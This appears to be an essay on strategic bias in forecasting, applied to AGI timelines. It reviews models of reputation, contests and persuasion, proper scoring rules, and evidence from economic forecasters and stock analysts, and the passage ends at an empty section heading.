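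The rivals have the same incentive. When they exaggerate too, their forecasts spread out and leave less to gain from standing apart. If C is the weight that everyone puts on private evidence, with precision τ, and the public evidence has precision ν, the contest settles where

(1 − C) × τ = C² × ν.

With equal precisions, 1 − C = C², so C is about 0.618, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecaster. Our forecaster publishes a date of mid-2037, about a year and a half earlier than an honest forecaster would.

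A reader who knows this can work backwards to the private evidence for 2033 and from there to 2039. The contest distorts the forecast but loses no information, whereas a forecaster protecting a reputation in front of a fully informed audience publishes something unbiased but vague. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two incentives in one model and find that they cancel exactly at only one balance. If concern for reputation is strong enough, forecasts become vague again. They conclude that an organiser who commits to judging forecasters only on relative accuracy may get more informative forecasts than one who judges each person's record as a whole.

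Contests can also lead forecasters with the same beliefs to publish different forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite earlier work on contestants who all have the same information. With enough contestants, the distribution of their published forecasts matches the probability distribution they share. In the example, about one contestant in six would publish a date before 2033, although all of them believed 2045 was the best estimate. A wide range of published timelines therefore does not prove that the forecasters hold different beliefs.

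### Persuasion

Sometimes a forecaster cares mainly about what the audience will do. Some companies and campaigners gain from an early date, while someone who opposes new regulation may gain from a late one. When Marinovic and colleagues add a reward for influencing the audience to their model, the forecast shifts by a constant amount in the rewarded direction. The shift is larger for better-informed forecasters and smaller when the public evidence is good. Readers who know the size of the shift can subtract it and lose no information.

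Subtracting the bias works in the model because its forecasters also compete on accuracy, so they lose something by moving further from the truth. It fails when a forecaster loses nothing by publishing an inaccurate number. Suppose the audience thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2027 to 2067, while the forecaster knows the exact date and wants the audience to plan for a date five years earlier. If the audience adds five years to whatever date it hears, the forecaster will name a date ten years too early. If the audience adds ten, the forecaster will name one fifteen years too early.

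*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares its theory with the standard model of such partisan advice, from Crawford and Sobel (1982). In that model, if both sides care about squared error, our forecaster can credibly convey only whether AGI will arrive before or after 2057. An audience that hears "before" plans for 2042, the middle of that period. It is right on average, but it cannot tell a forecaster who knows the date is 2028 from one who knows it is 2056. If the forecaster wanted the audience to plan ten years early instead of five, no statement would be credible.

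Readers also lose information when they don't know how much a particular forecaster shades. Suppose the prior is again 2045, half of all forecasters are honest, and the other half publish a date ten years earlier than they believe. Readers who can't tell them apart add five years to each published date, which is the right correction on average. They should also give the corrected date less weight, since part of its variation comes from shading. The best linear rule moves their estimate by about 0.74 years for each year that the corrected date differs from 2045.

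Suppose two forecasters both believe 2039. The honest one publishes 2039, which the reader corrects to 2044 and then discounts to about 2044.3. The other publishes 2029, and the reader ends up at 2036.8. The honest forecaster's belief is six years from the consensus, but publishing it moves the reader less than one year. Across all forecasters, the reader's errors average zero, but their standard deviation is 9.5 years instead of 8.5. Honest forecasters also now have a reason to shade, because readers no longer take their stated belief as their real one.

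Readers are better off if forecasters can prove what they say. In slides on a laboratory study of communication, Frechette (2017) contrasts three cases. When a sender wants something different from the receiver and can say anything, no information gets through. When senders can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, all of it gets through, because receivers treat silence as a sign of unfavourable evidence. Bayesian persuasion falls between these two cases. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to report, and the rule may include some lies.

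Frechette's study used an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver wins money for guessing the colour of a drawn ball, and the sender wins if the receiver guesses red. Suppose the sender commits to saying "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A receiver who hears "red" correctly infers a 50% chance that the ball is red, so may as well guess red. The receiver will then guess red two-thirds of the time and be right two-thirds of the time. Despite interpreting every message correctly, the receiver does no better than by always guessing blue without advice.

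For AI timelines, readers could check the data and calculations behind a forecast, but private impressions of unreleased systems are much harder to verify.

### Reputation in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely observe what a professional forecaster privately believes. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem by running an experiment with 94 people at Bocconi University in Milan. They used balls with an opaque shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. In one urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other the two colors were unrelated. Each ball was equally likely to come from either urn, and neither player knew which.

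A reporter saw the shell and reported a colour to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more for a higher estimate, and the evaluator earned more for an accurate one. The shell stands for a forecaster's private evidence, the core for the eventual outcome and the urn for the forecaster's skill.

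Either six or eight of every ten cores were blue, and everyone knew the proportion. Reporters could lie only about an orange shell, and they decided whether to do so before seeing the shell. With six blue cores in ten, a core with an orange shell is probably orange, so a reporter whom the evaluator trusts does better by reporting honestly. With eight, the core is more likely to be blue even if the shell is orange, and a reporter does better by saying "blue" whatever the evaluator believes.

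| | Six blue cores in ten (more uncertain) | Eight blue cores in ten (less uncertain) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a blue core after an orange shell | 33% | 57% |
| Reporters' gain from lying, in points of the evaluator's estimate | −2.4 | +10.4 |
| Plans to misreport, with human evaluators | 51% | 63% |
| Plans to misreport, with computers that trusted every report | 34% | 66% |
| Evaluators' implied belief that reporters were truthful (median) | 50% | 65% |

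As Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory predicts, reporters lied more when the outcome was less uncertain. If the same holds for AI timelines, forecasters will be most reluctant to publish contrary evidence when the field is most confident. The theory predicted individual behavior less well. Only 15% of reporters switched between honesty and lying as it predicted. About 30% mostly told the truth in both conditions, even though lying clearly earned more in one of them, and Meloso and colleagues suggest that they disliked lying. Another 41% mostly lied in both, even though lying slightly reduced their earnings in the condition with six blue cores.

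The evaluators' estimates implied that they trusted reporters more in the condition where reporters lied more. With eight blue cores, when a reporter said "blue" and the core was orange, evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, although the reporters' actual behaviour justified 44%. Meloso and colleagues found that the evaluators' behaviour was consistent with mistaking accurate reports for honest ones and inaccurate reports for lies. With eight blue cores, a reporter who always says "blue" will usually be accurate, and so would seem honest to these evaluators.

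Participants were more truthful when they were sure to be believed, in cases where honesty could benefit them. When 47 new participants faced computers programmed to believe every report, the share of truthful plans rose from 49% to 66% with six blue cores but barely changed with eight. Another 48 participants, who faced computers that learned from experience how honest reporters were, behaved much like those facing human evaluators.

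Unlike timeline forecasters, the participants knew the exact odds and learned the outcome of each report immediately. The experiment shows that reputation can cause this kind of misreporting, but it doesn't measure how much professionals misreport in this way.

### Scoring rules and truthful contests

Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputational problem arises because the audience tries to infer the forecaster's evidence from the forecast. If the audience could commit to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, forecasters would again do best to publish their honest forecast. Meloso and colleagues similarly recommend tying experts' rewards to the accuracy of their statements. Marinovic and colleagues discuss anonymous surveys, which remove public credit and blame, but note that forecasters often seem to submit the number they have already prepared for publication.

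For probabilities, an organiser can reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule. The quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is 1 − (y − x)², where y is the published probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score of

1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

Only the last term depends on what the forecaster publishes, and it is zero when y = p. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 but publishes 50% loses 0.04 points on average.

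Scoring rules that normally reward honesty can stop doing so when only the best score wins anything. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both publish their beliefs, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. If the first instead publishes a number above 90% while the second stays honest, the first wins whenever the event happens, and so expects an 80% chance. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds more generally that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. This can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident to readers who take their numbers at face value.

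A contest to name the closest date can also reward a forecaster for publishing something other than their median estimate. Suppose three forecasters all think AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2050. If all three publish the median, 2040, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one publishes 2039 instead, that forecaster wins if AGI arrives before the middle of 2039, which has a 47.5% chance.

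Andrew Landgraf did this when he won a 2017 competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball results. He explained afterwards that he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, and then looked for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without any element of chance, can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Their solution is a lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning, and the organiser adjusts it according to how that forecaster's score R compares with the average score of the others:

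chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own R − average R of the others).

The idea comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which proposed paying forecasters by the same comparison. Forecasters cannot change their rivals' scores, so they have the best chance of winning when they maximize their own expected score, which they do by publishing what they believe. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time by publishing 80%, but only 49.4% by publishing 95%.

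The lottery's weakness is also clear from those two numbers. Forecasters have little incentive to be honest, and the winner is close to random. In a contest with n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so with 100 entrants even a perfect forecaster facing very poor rivals would win at most 2% of the time. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that makes honesty the best strategy picks the better forecaster more reliably than this lottery.

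With many events, they recommend holding a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This requires that the events be independent and that forecasters believe they are. Timeline questions don't meet that condition. If AI progress is faster than expected, most milestones will come early together, so a hundred questions about them may provide little more information than a few. Witkowski and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where every event is a copy of the first, no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster, however many questions it includes. The organiser would also have to wait for the answers before awarding the prize, which could take decades for some timelines.

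## Evidence on economic forecasters

Economists forecast growth, inflation and interest rates every few months, and the outcomes are known within a year or two. Their records are long enough to test the models of herding, exaggeration and persuasion described above. Since forecasters' private beliefs are almost never on record, researchers infer their motives from patterns in the errors.

Most of the studies below use one of three American sources. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters collects forecasts from about 40 people each quarter and publishes them without names. *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly newsletter, names the firm behind each forecast. The Greenbook contains the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the Fed's interest-rate committee, and the Fed releases it only after five years.

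### Tests for bias, slow revision and lopsided costs

The simplest test is to average the forecast errors. Someone who always reports the mean of a correct predictive distribution will have errors that average about zero. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, calculate the averages for 15 series in the Philadelphia survey. The consensus forecast of real GDP growth was 0.26 percentage points too high on average, with a standard error of 0.19, which could be chance. The forecast of the three-month Treasury rate was 0.51 points too high, with a standard error of 0.16. Chance is unlikely to explain that error, but the forecasters need not have been dishonest. Interest rates trended downwards for decades, and they were probably slow to believe the fall would continue.

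The economist William Nordhaus proposed a stricter test in a 1987 paper, *Forecasting Efficiency*. It uses a series of forecasts of the same outcome, such as growth in 2027, made at different times. An honest forecaster who already expects to raise the forecast next quarter should raise it now. If F(t) is the forecast at time t and the forecaster reports means, then

average of [F(t) − F(t − 1)], given everything known at t − 1, = 0.

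If forecasts are efficient, earlier revisions cannot predict later ones, and the latest revision cannot predict the final error. A forecaster who comes to believe that growth will be 3% rather than 2%, but publishes 2.2%, 2.4% and 2.6% on the way there, fails this test. Nordhaus found this kind of gradual adjustment in published forecasts. Reputation is one possible cause. According to *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, a Barcelona School of Economics summary of work by Isaac Baley and Javier Turén, forecasters who revise too often can seem erratic and may have to justify each change to supervisors or clients.

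Nordhaus's test applies to one forecaster at a time. An average of honest forecasts can fail it, because each forecaster sees only part of the evidence and responds cautiously to that part in case it is noise. Averaging cancels the noise but not the caution, so the average moves too little. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* (2024), show the difference in inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020. When the average forecast for the coming year rose by one point, inflation typically came in another 1.1 points above the new average, so the group had moved too little. When an individual raised a forecast by one point, inflation came in about 0.2 points below the new forecast, so the individual had moved too far. For the same reason, the repeated shift of the Metaculus median for AGI to earlier dates does not show that anyone on the platform was shading.

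The test can also mislead when the forecast is a date. Suppose an honest forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, whatever has happened before. The mean wait is then always ten years, so the forecaster moves the date one year later after each year without the event. The revisions average zero only if the record includes the cases in which the event happened and the date moved nine years earlier. Anyone who studies AI timelines before AGI arrives sees only the cases in which the event has not happened, so this honest forecaster would seem to fail the test.

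Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann developed a third method, which starts from the errors and works back to the costs. They set it out in 2005 and took it to survey data in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2008). Suppose that growth forecasts exceeded the outcome in 70 of 100 quarters. Under lin-lin loss the best forecast is a quantile, and these forecasts behave like 70% quantiles. The costs that would make the 70% quantile the best choice satisfy

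cost of forecasting too low / cost of forecasting too high = 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3.

Even with 100 independent quarters, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval is 61% to 79% for the share and 1.6 to 3.8 for the cost ratio.

Researchers can also use the method to reject lopsided costs as an explanation. If the costs are fixed, the forecasts should be too high 70% of the time, regardless of what the forecaster knew at the time. Suppose they were too high in 90% of the quarters that followed strong growth and 50% of those that followed weak growth. The overall share could still be 70%, but no single cost ratio would fit both halves. Either the forecaster misused information or the costs changed. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann argue that the older tests, which assume symmetrical costs, go wrong even when costs are only slightly asymmetric.

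### Other explanations for the same errors

Asymmetric losses would explain the 70 quarters without any mistake or dishonesty, but there are several other possible explanations. The forecaster may be too optimistic. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, someone who sincerely overestimates growth by an average of 0.8 points will be too high about 70% of the time.

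Alternatively, the risks may be skewed. Suppose growth can be anywhere between −3% and 5%, with the probability rising steadily to a peak at 2.6% and then falling steadily to zero. The mean is about 1.5%. A forecaster who reports the most likely outcome, 2.6%, will be too high 70% of the time, even with correct beliefs and symmetric losses.

A forecaster who shades can leave the same record. A finance ministry might publish a high growth forecast to make planned spending look affordable, while its staff privately expect lower growth.

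The implied cost ratio also depends on how costs grow with the size of the error. If they grow with its square, the estimate uses the total size of the misses on each side instead of their number. Suppose the 70 forecasts that were too high missed by half a point on average, and the other 30 by a full point. The totals are 35 and 30 points, so the implied cost ratio falls from 7/3 to 7/6, which is close to equal costs.

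Some patterns may also be chance results of the period studied. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that researchers who claim that forecasts are irrational should be able to predict forecasters' errors in new data. The regressions in this literature often fail to predict them, though the bias in interest rate forecasts is one of the exceptions.

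A count of errors can't identify the motive, so researchers compare forecasters who have similar information but different incentives.

### Employers, age and accuracy

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) compared forecasters by employer in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They reasoned that an industrial company wants an accurate forecast for its own planning, while an independent consultant has more to gain from the publicity of having come closest. Forecasters did receive such publicity. *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner for its most accurate forecaster, and when President Clinton nominated Lawrence Meyer to the Federal Reserve's board in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's best forecast.

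The sample contains 1,197 forecasts of the next year's real growth, which 129 firms contributed to the newsletter's December issues between 1976 and 1995. On average, industrial corporations were 0.37 percentage points from the consensus and independent forecasters were 0.82, with banks, econometric modelling firms and securities firms in between. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus but less than 1% of the variation in whether a forecast was above or below it. This suggests that forecasters cared more about standing out than about promoting good or bad news.

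Independent forecasters also had the largest errors. That could be because they sacrificed accuracy for publicity, or because they had fewer staff or less skill, and Laster and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Four of the 38 firms with long records in their data beat the consensus in 1977–86 and ten did in 1987–95, but none did in both periods. A firm that cared only about accuracy could usually have improved its record by staying close to the consensus.

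Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann had examined the same puzzle in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (1996), using forecasts of the US Treasury bill rate. Laster and colleagues describe their finding that when a forecaster went 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) above the previous month's consensus, the forecast ended up 5.6 to 7.9 basis points further above the outcome. More than half of a typical departure from the consensus was therefore a mistake.

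In Ehrbeck and Waldmann's models, less able forecasters imitate the habits of abler ones to look competent. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected this strategic explanation because the forecasters who strayed furthest from the consensus were the least accurate, so straying should have hurt their reputations as well as their accuracy. They suggested instead that forecasters honestly overrate their own judgement. Laster and colleagues reply that clients reward forecasts that come true and care little about a forecaster's style. This reply works for a contest, in which one well-publicised win can make up for several misses. Ehrbeck and Waldmann's results are therefore evidence against strategic imitation, but they do not rule out forecasting to win such a contest.

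Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (working paper 1995, journal publication 2002) examined two decades of year-end forecasts in *Business Week*. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. Lamont, who had spent two years at a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine, "What they get paid for is their reputation." On this view, a young forecaster who departs from the consensus and is wrong may lose a job, while a well-known one can take the risk. But the same pattern would appear if forecasters grew more overconfident, or if lucky bold forecasters stayed in the business longest.

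Tom Stark, an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, repeated Lamont's test on the Survey of Professional Forecasters in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), and his results contradicted Lamont's. Stark suggested that a difference in method between the two surveys could explain the conflict. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey withholds forecasters' names. If anonymity is the reason, forecasters stray from the consensus only when they can get credit for it, which overconfidence would not explain.

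### Overreaction in an anonymous survey

Anonymity may do less to keep forecasts honest than it seems to, because forecasters may send an anonymous survey the number they have already prepared for the public, as Marinovic and colleagues suspected. When the European Central Bank asked its survey panel about this in 2013, 82% said they gave their latest available forecast and only 18% said they made a new one, according to Gemmi and Valchev's slides on their paper.

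This weakens the simplest explanation of Stark's result. If the Philadelphia survey mostly contains public forecasts, anonymity should not have made much difference, and something else must explain the conflict with Lamont.

Gemmi and Valchev use the survey to look for traces of the public contest. Their test separates a forecaster's own evidence from evidence that everybody has. For the latter they use the last published consensus, which every participant can see before the next round. They then fit

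error = constant + β₁ × (own revision) + β₂ × (last consensus − own previous forecast).

For an honest forecaster who reports means, β₁ and β₂ are both zero, because nothing known when the forecast is made can predict its error. If forecasters exaggerate their own evidence and neglect what everyone knows, β₁ is negative and β₂ is positive. For forecasts three quarters ahead, β₂ was positive and statistically significant for all 15 series. β₁ was negative for 13 series, and significantly so for 12 of them.

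For real GDP growth, the two coefficients were −0.34 and 0.57. Suppose a forecaster predicted 2% last time, then saw a consensus of 3%, and now predicts 2.5%. Ignoring the constant, the predicted error is −0.34 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 1 = 0.4. Growth would therefore be 2.9% on average, so the forecaster should have moved almost all the way to the consensus.

Gemmi and Valchev then ran the same test on the Greenbook. The Fed's staff write it for colleagues and do not compete for clients, so they have less reason to stand out.

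| Forecast, three quarters ahead | Private forecasters, β₁ | Private forecasters, β₂ | Fed staff, β₁ | Fed staff, β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | −0.34 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GDP price inflation | −0.68 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Consumer price inflation | −0.48 | 0.68 | −0.03 | 1.11 |
| Industrial production | −0.59 | 0.79 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Housing starts | −0.58 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
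| Unemployment | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| State and local government spending | −0.83 | 0.93 | −0.60 | 0.38 |

The contrast is clear for industrial production, housing and unemployment, but weaker for prices. The Fed's β₂ for consumer prices is larger than the private forecasters', and its β₂ for GDP prices has a standard error of 0.37, so the true value could be as high as 0.81. The Fed's staff also differ from private forecasters in more than their incentives. They work as a team and have a large research department, which may keep them from overrating one person's hunch.

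Another of their tests uses the latest official figure for the variable, which is also public. Private forecasters underweighted it too, but by less than they underweighted the consensus. This is what we would expect if they wanted to differ from their rivals, since the consensus shows where their rivals stand.

Broer and Kohlhas analyse the same survey and reach a different conclusion. They find that inflation forecasters give the last consensus too much weight, overreact to past inflation, and underreact to the unemployment rate and the exchange rate. They show that strategic models predict errors unrelated to any public information, so a mixture of overreaction and underreaction is evidence against those models. Gemmi and Valchev reply that the level of the consensus is the wrong measure, because only the gap between the consensus and the forecaster's previous forecast is news. With that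 correction they find underreaction throughout. The correction seems right in principle, but they concede in their slides that their basic model predicts no relation between errors and this gap when the gap is tested alone, whereas the data show a relation. They can match the data only by assuming that forecasters have different prior beliefs.

Broer and Kohlhas blame overconfidence, arguing that forecasters overreact to private evidence because they honestly believe it is better than it is. They show that forecasters' 95% intervals for inflation contained the outcome only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on how the intervals are calculated. They also find that Philadelphia forecasters at financial firms and those at other companies revised their inflation forecasts too far by almost the same amount, with a coefficient of −0.38 for each group. This counts against the strategic explanation,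 because non-financial companies should gain less from publicity, and Laster and colleagues found that industrial corporations' forecasts were closest to the consensus. *Peer influence in macroeconomic predictions* also favours a behavioural explanation. It found that economists in a Bloomberg survey overreacted to other economists' recent errors and underreacted to their own.

Carelessness could also contribute. If forecasters publish their honest belief plus a random slip, an upward slip raises the forecast and the revision and lowers the error, which makes β₁ negative. The consensus contains less of this noise, so it helps to predict the outcome, which makes β₂ positive. Gemmi and Valchev's results hold when they remove extreme forecasts, but that would leave many small slips in the data.

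An experiment described by Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025) in *Determinants of Professional Forecasting* could help to separate these explanations. It uses the monthly panel of financial experts run by ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim. Participants forecast German GDP growth, and the researchers tell a random subset what share of the panel gave a lower forecast than they did last time. An earlier study of the panel, *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters* (2009), found that members' forecasts depended strongly on what they expected the average forecast to be, which could reflect either herding or learning. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute any difference between the groups to the information about other forecasters. Participants who learn that their forecast was far above the rest should usually move towards the others if they want to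 be accurate, but have less reason to move if they enjoy standing out. No results appear to have been published yet.

### Central banks and governments

The estimator of asymmetric losses most naturally applies to forecasts made inside institutions, where somebody acts on them. Carlos Capistrán took this approach to the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (2008). The staff's inflation forecasts were too low on average from the late 1960s until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too high afterwards. Capistrán estimated the losses that would make each set of forecasts rational. The implied loss from inflation above the Fed's target was smaller than the loss from inflation below it before Volcker's appointment, and larger afterwards. Once Capistrán allowed for these losses, the forecasts looked rational.

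The later tendency to forecast too much inflation makes sense for a central bank that had just fought double-digit inflation and did not want to miss its return. But honest mistakes could also explain the errors in both periods. Forecasters used to the stable prices of the early 1960s might have underestimated inflation in the 1970s, and forecasters used to the 1970s might have been slow to believe that inflation had fallen, as they later were with interest rates. In the Greenbook data that Gemmi and Valchev use, inflation in GDP prices was on average only 0.07 percentage points below the forecast, perhaps because the errors from the two periods cancel.

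Capistrán's result can be true even though Gemmi and Valchev use the Greenbook as their honest benchmark. Adding half a point to every inflation forecast doesn't change the revisions, and the constant in Gemmi and Valchev's equation absorbs the half point. Their test can detect exaggeration but not a constant bias in one direction, which readers of AI timelines would most like to know about.

Governments have a more obvious reason to bias their forecasts. Jeffrey Frankel, in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), found that official forecasts of growth and budget balances were too optimistic on average in a large group of countries. The optimism was greater during booms, for forecasts further ahead, and in euro countries, which are subject to a limit on budget deficits. A government under such a limit can appear to comply by forecasting higher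 growth. Chile largely avoided the problem after it handed key assumptions, such as trend growth and the long-run copper price, to independent experts. These comparisons are better evidence of motive than an average error is, because they link the bias to rules that change how much a government benefits from an optimistic forecast. They are not conclusive, since euro countries may also have had worse luck with growth.

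Private forecasters sometimes have a stake in political outcomes too. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* examines whether forecasters tried to influence the 2016 Brexit referendum. Those with more at stake in the result and more influence published gloomier forecasts of British growth than others. They may have wanted to sway voters, or they may have studied the risks of Brexit more closely because they had more to lose.

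A few surveys allow a more direct check because they collect a probability distribution as well as a single number from each forecaster. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) compared the two in the Philadelphia survey in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*. They found that forecasters summarised their distributions in different ways, and that their single numbers tended to be more optimistic than the middle of their distributions. A mistaken view of the economy cannot explain this gap, since each forecaster gave both answers at the same time. The gap could still reflect an honest choice of a different summary, such as the mode. The comparison would also not detect a forecaster who shades both answers.

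### The size of the exaggeration

Gemmi and Valchev estimate how much forecasters exaggerate by assuming that each one chooses the forecast f that minimises the average of

(f − outcome)² − λ × (f − average forecast)².

The first term is the cost of being wrong and the second is the reward for standing out. When λ is zero, the forecaster reports an honest mean. Otherwise the solution is

f − expected average forecast = (honest mean − expected average forecast) / (1 − λ).

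If λ is 0.5, for example, forecasters publish numbers twice as far from the expected consensus as their beliefs are. The table shows the estimates for five series, using figures from the slides. Disagreement here is the spread of forecasts across the panel.

| Series | Estimated λ | How many times further from the expected consensus than the belief | True disagreement as a share of published disagreement |
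|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment | 0.25 | 1.3 | 82% |
| Real GDP growth | 0.47 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.61 | 2.6 | 27% |
| Nominal GDP growth | 0.74 | 3.8 | 19% |
| GDP price inflation | 0.88 | 8.3 | 6% |

The last row is hard to believe, because it implies that economists nearly all agree in private about inflation but publish a wide range of forecasts for strategic reasons. The model also reproduces only part of the pattern in the data. Its predicted β₂ is 0.13 for real GDP, against an observed 0.57, and 0.31 for GDP price inflation, against 0.81. Because the model attributes all overreaction to strategy, its estimates are better read as upper limits. Overconfidence and carelessness probably explain some of the overreaction, and Broer and Kohlhas's comparison of financial and non-financial firms suggests that they explain a large share. *Biased surveys* (Gemmi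 and Valchev 2026), the journal version, still concludes that forecasts exaggerate beliefs.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann's results give a rough comparison from a different market and method. If 56% to 79% of a departure from the consensus was a mistake, forecasters moved 2.3 to 4.8 times as far from it as the evidence justified. That range also combines the effects of strategy and overconfidence. All causes together could therefore plausibly double forecasters' distance from the consensus, but nobody has shown that strategy alone does.

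Exaggeration on this scale affects disagreement between forecasters more than it affects accuracy. In Broer and Kohlhas's inflation data, a forecaster's own revision and the last consensus together explain less than 5% of the variation in individual errors. Most of the rest came from events the forecasters did not foresee.

Exaggeration may even improve the average forecast. Forecasters who overweight their private evidence add more of it to the average, where their individual mistakes largely cancel. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the consensus forecast of real GDP has a mean squared error of 0.78, compared with 1.14 for an average of the same forecasters' honest beliefs. If AI forecasters behaved like these economists, the average of their published dates would be useful even though each exaggerated.

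## Evidence on stock analysts

Gemmi and Valchev compared economists who had different incentives, but neither group's incentives had changed, so it remained hard to tell strategy from overconfidence. Researchers have found events that did change the incentives of stock analysts. Most of the analysts they study work for brokerage firms, which earn commissions when clients trade shares. The analysts forecast companies' earnings per share (the year's profit divided by the number of shares) and recommend that clients buy, hold or sell.

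Stock analysts' forecasts are unusually well documented. Commercial databases store each forecast with its date, its author and the author's employer, and the company announces the true figure within about a year. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) uses forecasts made between 1983 and 2000 by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage firms, covering 8,441 American companies. Because the database lists employers, researchers can follow analysts' careers and compare analysts whose employers do business with a company with analysts of the same company whose employers don't.

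Analysts' earnings forecasts are too optimistic on average. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud studied American, European, British and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004. The average forecast was about 60% too high a year before the announcement and 10% too high a month before. A year ahead, assuming that a company would repeat last year's earnings gave errors of similar size and less bias.

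As with economists, analysts' average error does not show their motive. Suppose nine companies beat their forecasts by one cent a share, and a tenth loses a lawsuit and falls short by 50 cents. The average forecast is then 4.1 cents too high, although nine of the ten were too low. Honest analysts who report medians will look optimistic on average if bad surprises are larger than good ones. Errors are also correlated, because a recession hurts many companies at once, so thousands of forecasts provide far fewer independent tests. *Are Financial Analysts Forecasts Of Corporate Profits Rational?* (1998) allowed for this correlation and one other complication, and could not reject the hypothesis that analysts were rational. Stronger evidence comes from comparing analysts who gain different amounts from optimism.

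### Access to company managers

Managers know more about their company than anyone else, and they may talk less to an analyst who has embarrassed them. *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) models analysts who accept some bias in exchange for better access to managers. In this model, the forecast with the smallest expected error is optimistic.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest analyst gets no help from managers and makes errors with a standard deviation of 10 cents, which is a variance of 100. Each cent of optimism wins information that reduces the variance by 10. An analyst who publishes b cents more than they believe then has an expected squared error of

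b² + 100 − 10b.

The expected squared error is lowest at a bias of b = 5 cents, where it is 75, compared with 100 for the honest analyst. Investors who know about the bias can subtract it, which reduces the squared error to 50, so the shading gives them a better forecast.

Lim found that individual analysts' forecasts fitted the model, with a bias that varied predictably with the characteristics of the analyst and the company. This evidence is indirect because the data include forecasts but not conversations with managers, and analysts may be sincerely more optimistic about some kinds of company.

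### Investment-banking business

Many brokerage firms belong to investment banks, which also earn fees from initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. The bank in charge of an IPO is the lead underwriter. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, by Michaely and Womack, cites surveys in which about 75% of executives taking companies public named the underwriter's research department and analyst as key factors in choosing a bank. The paper also quotes a Morgan Stanley memo setting out the policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

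The study covered 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Within a year of the offerings, the lead underwriters' own analysts issued 112 buy recommendations and analysts at other firms issued 102. The table shows how the shares performed relative to those of similar-sized companies.

| Period | Recommended by the underwriter's analyst | Recommended by another analyst |
|---|---|---|
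| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The following year, including those three days | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year the gap was 18.4 percentage points. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 34 points. Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, as they would if they wanted to support the price. Investors seem to have corrected for this only slightly. They reacted less to the underwriters' recommendations, but the difference was only 1.7 points and could be due to chance.

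Some banks may have had worse analysts. To check this, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own IPO clients with its recommendations of other newly listed companies. At 12 of 14 large underwriters, the recommended companies that were not clients did better. The study could not rule out sincere optimism, because a company may choose the bank that honestly values it most highly, and analysts who have worked on an offering may become attached to the company.

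### Promotion and dismissal

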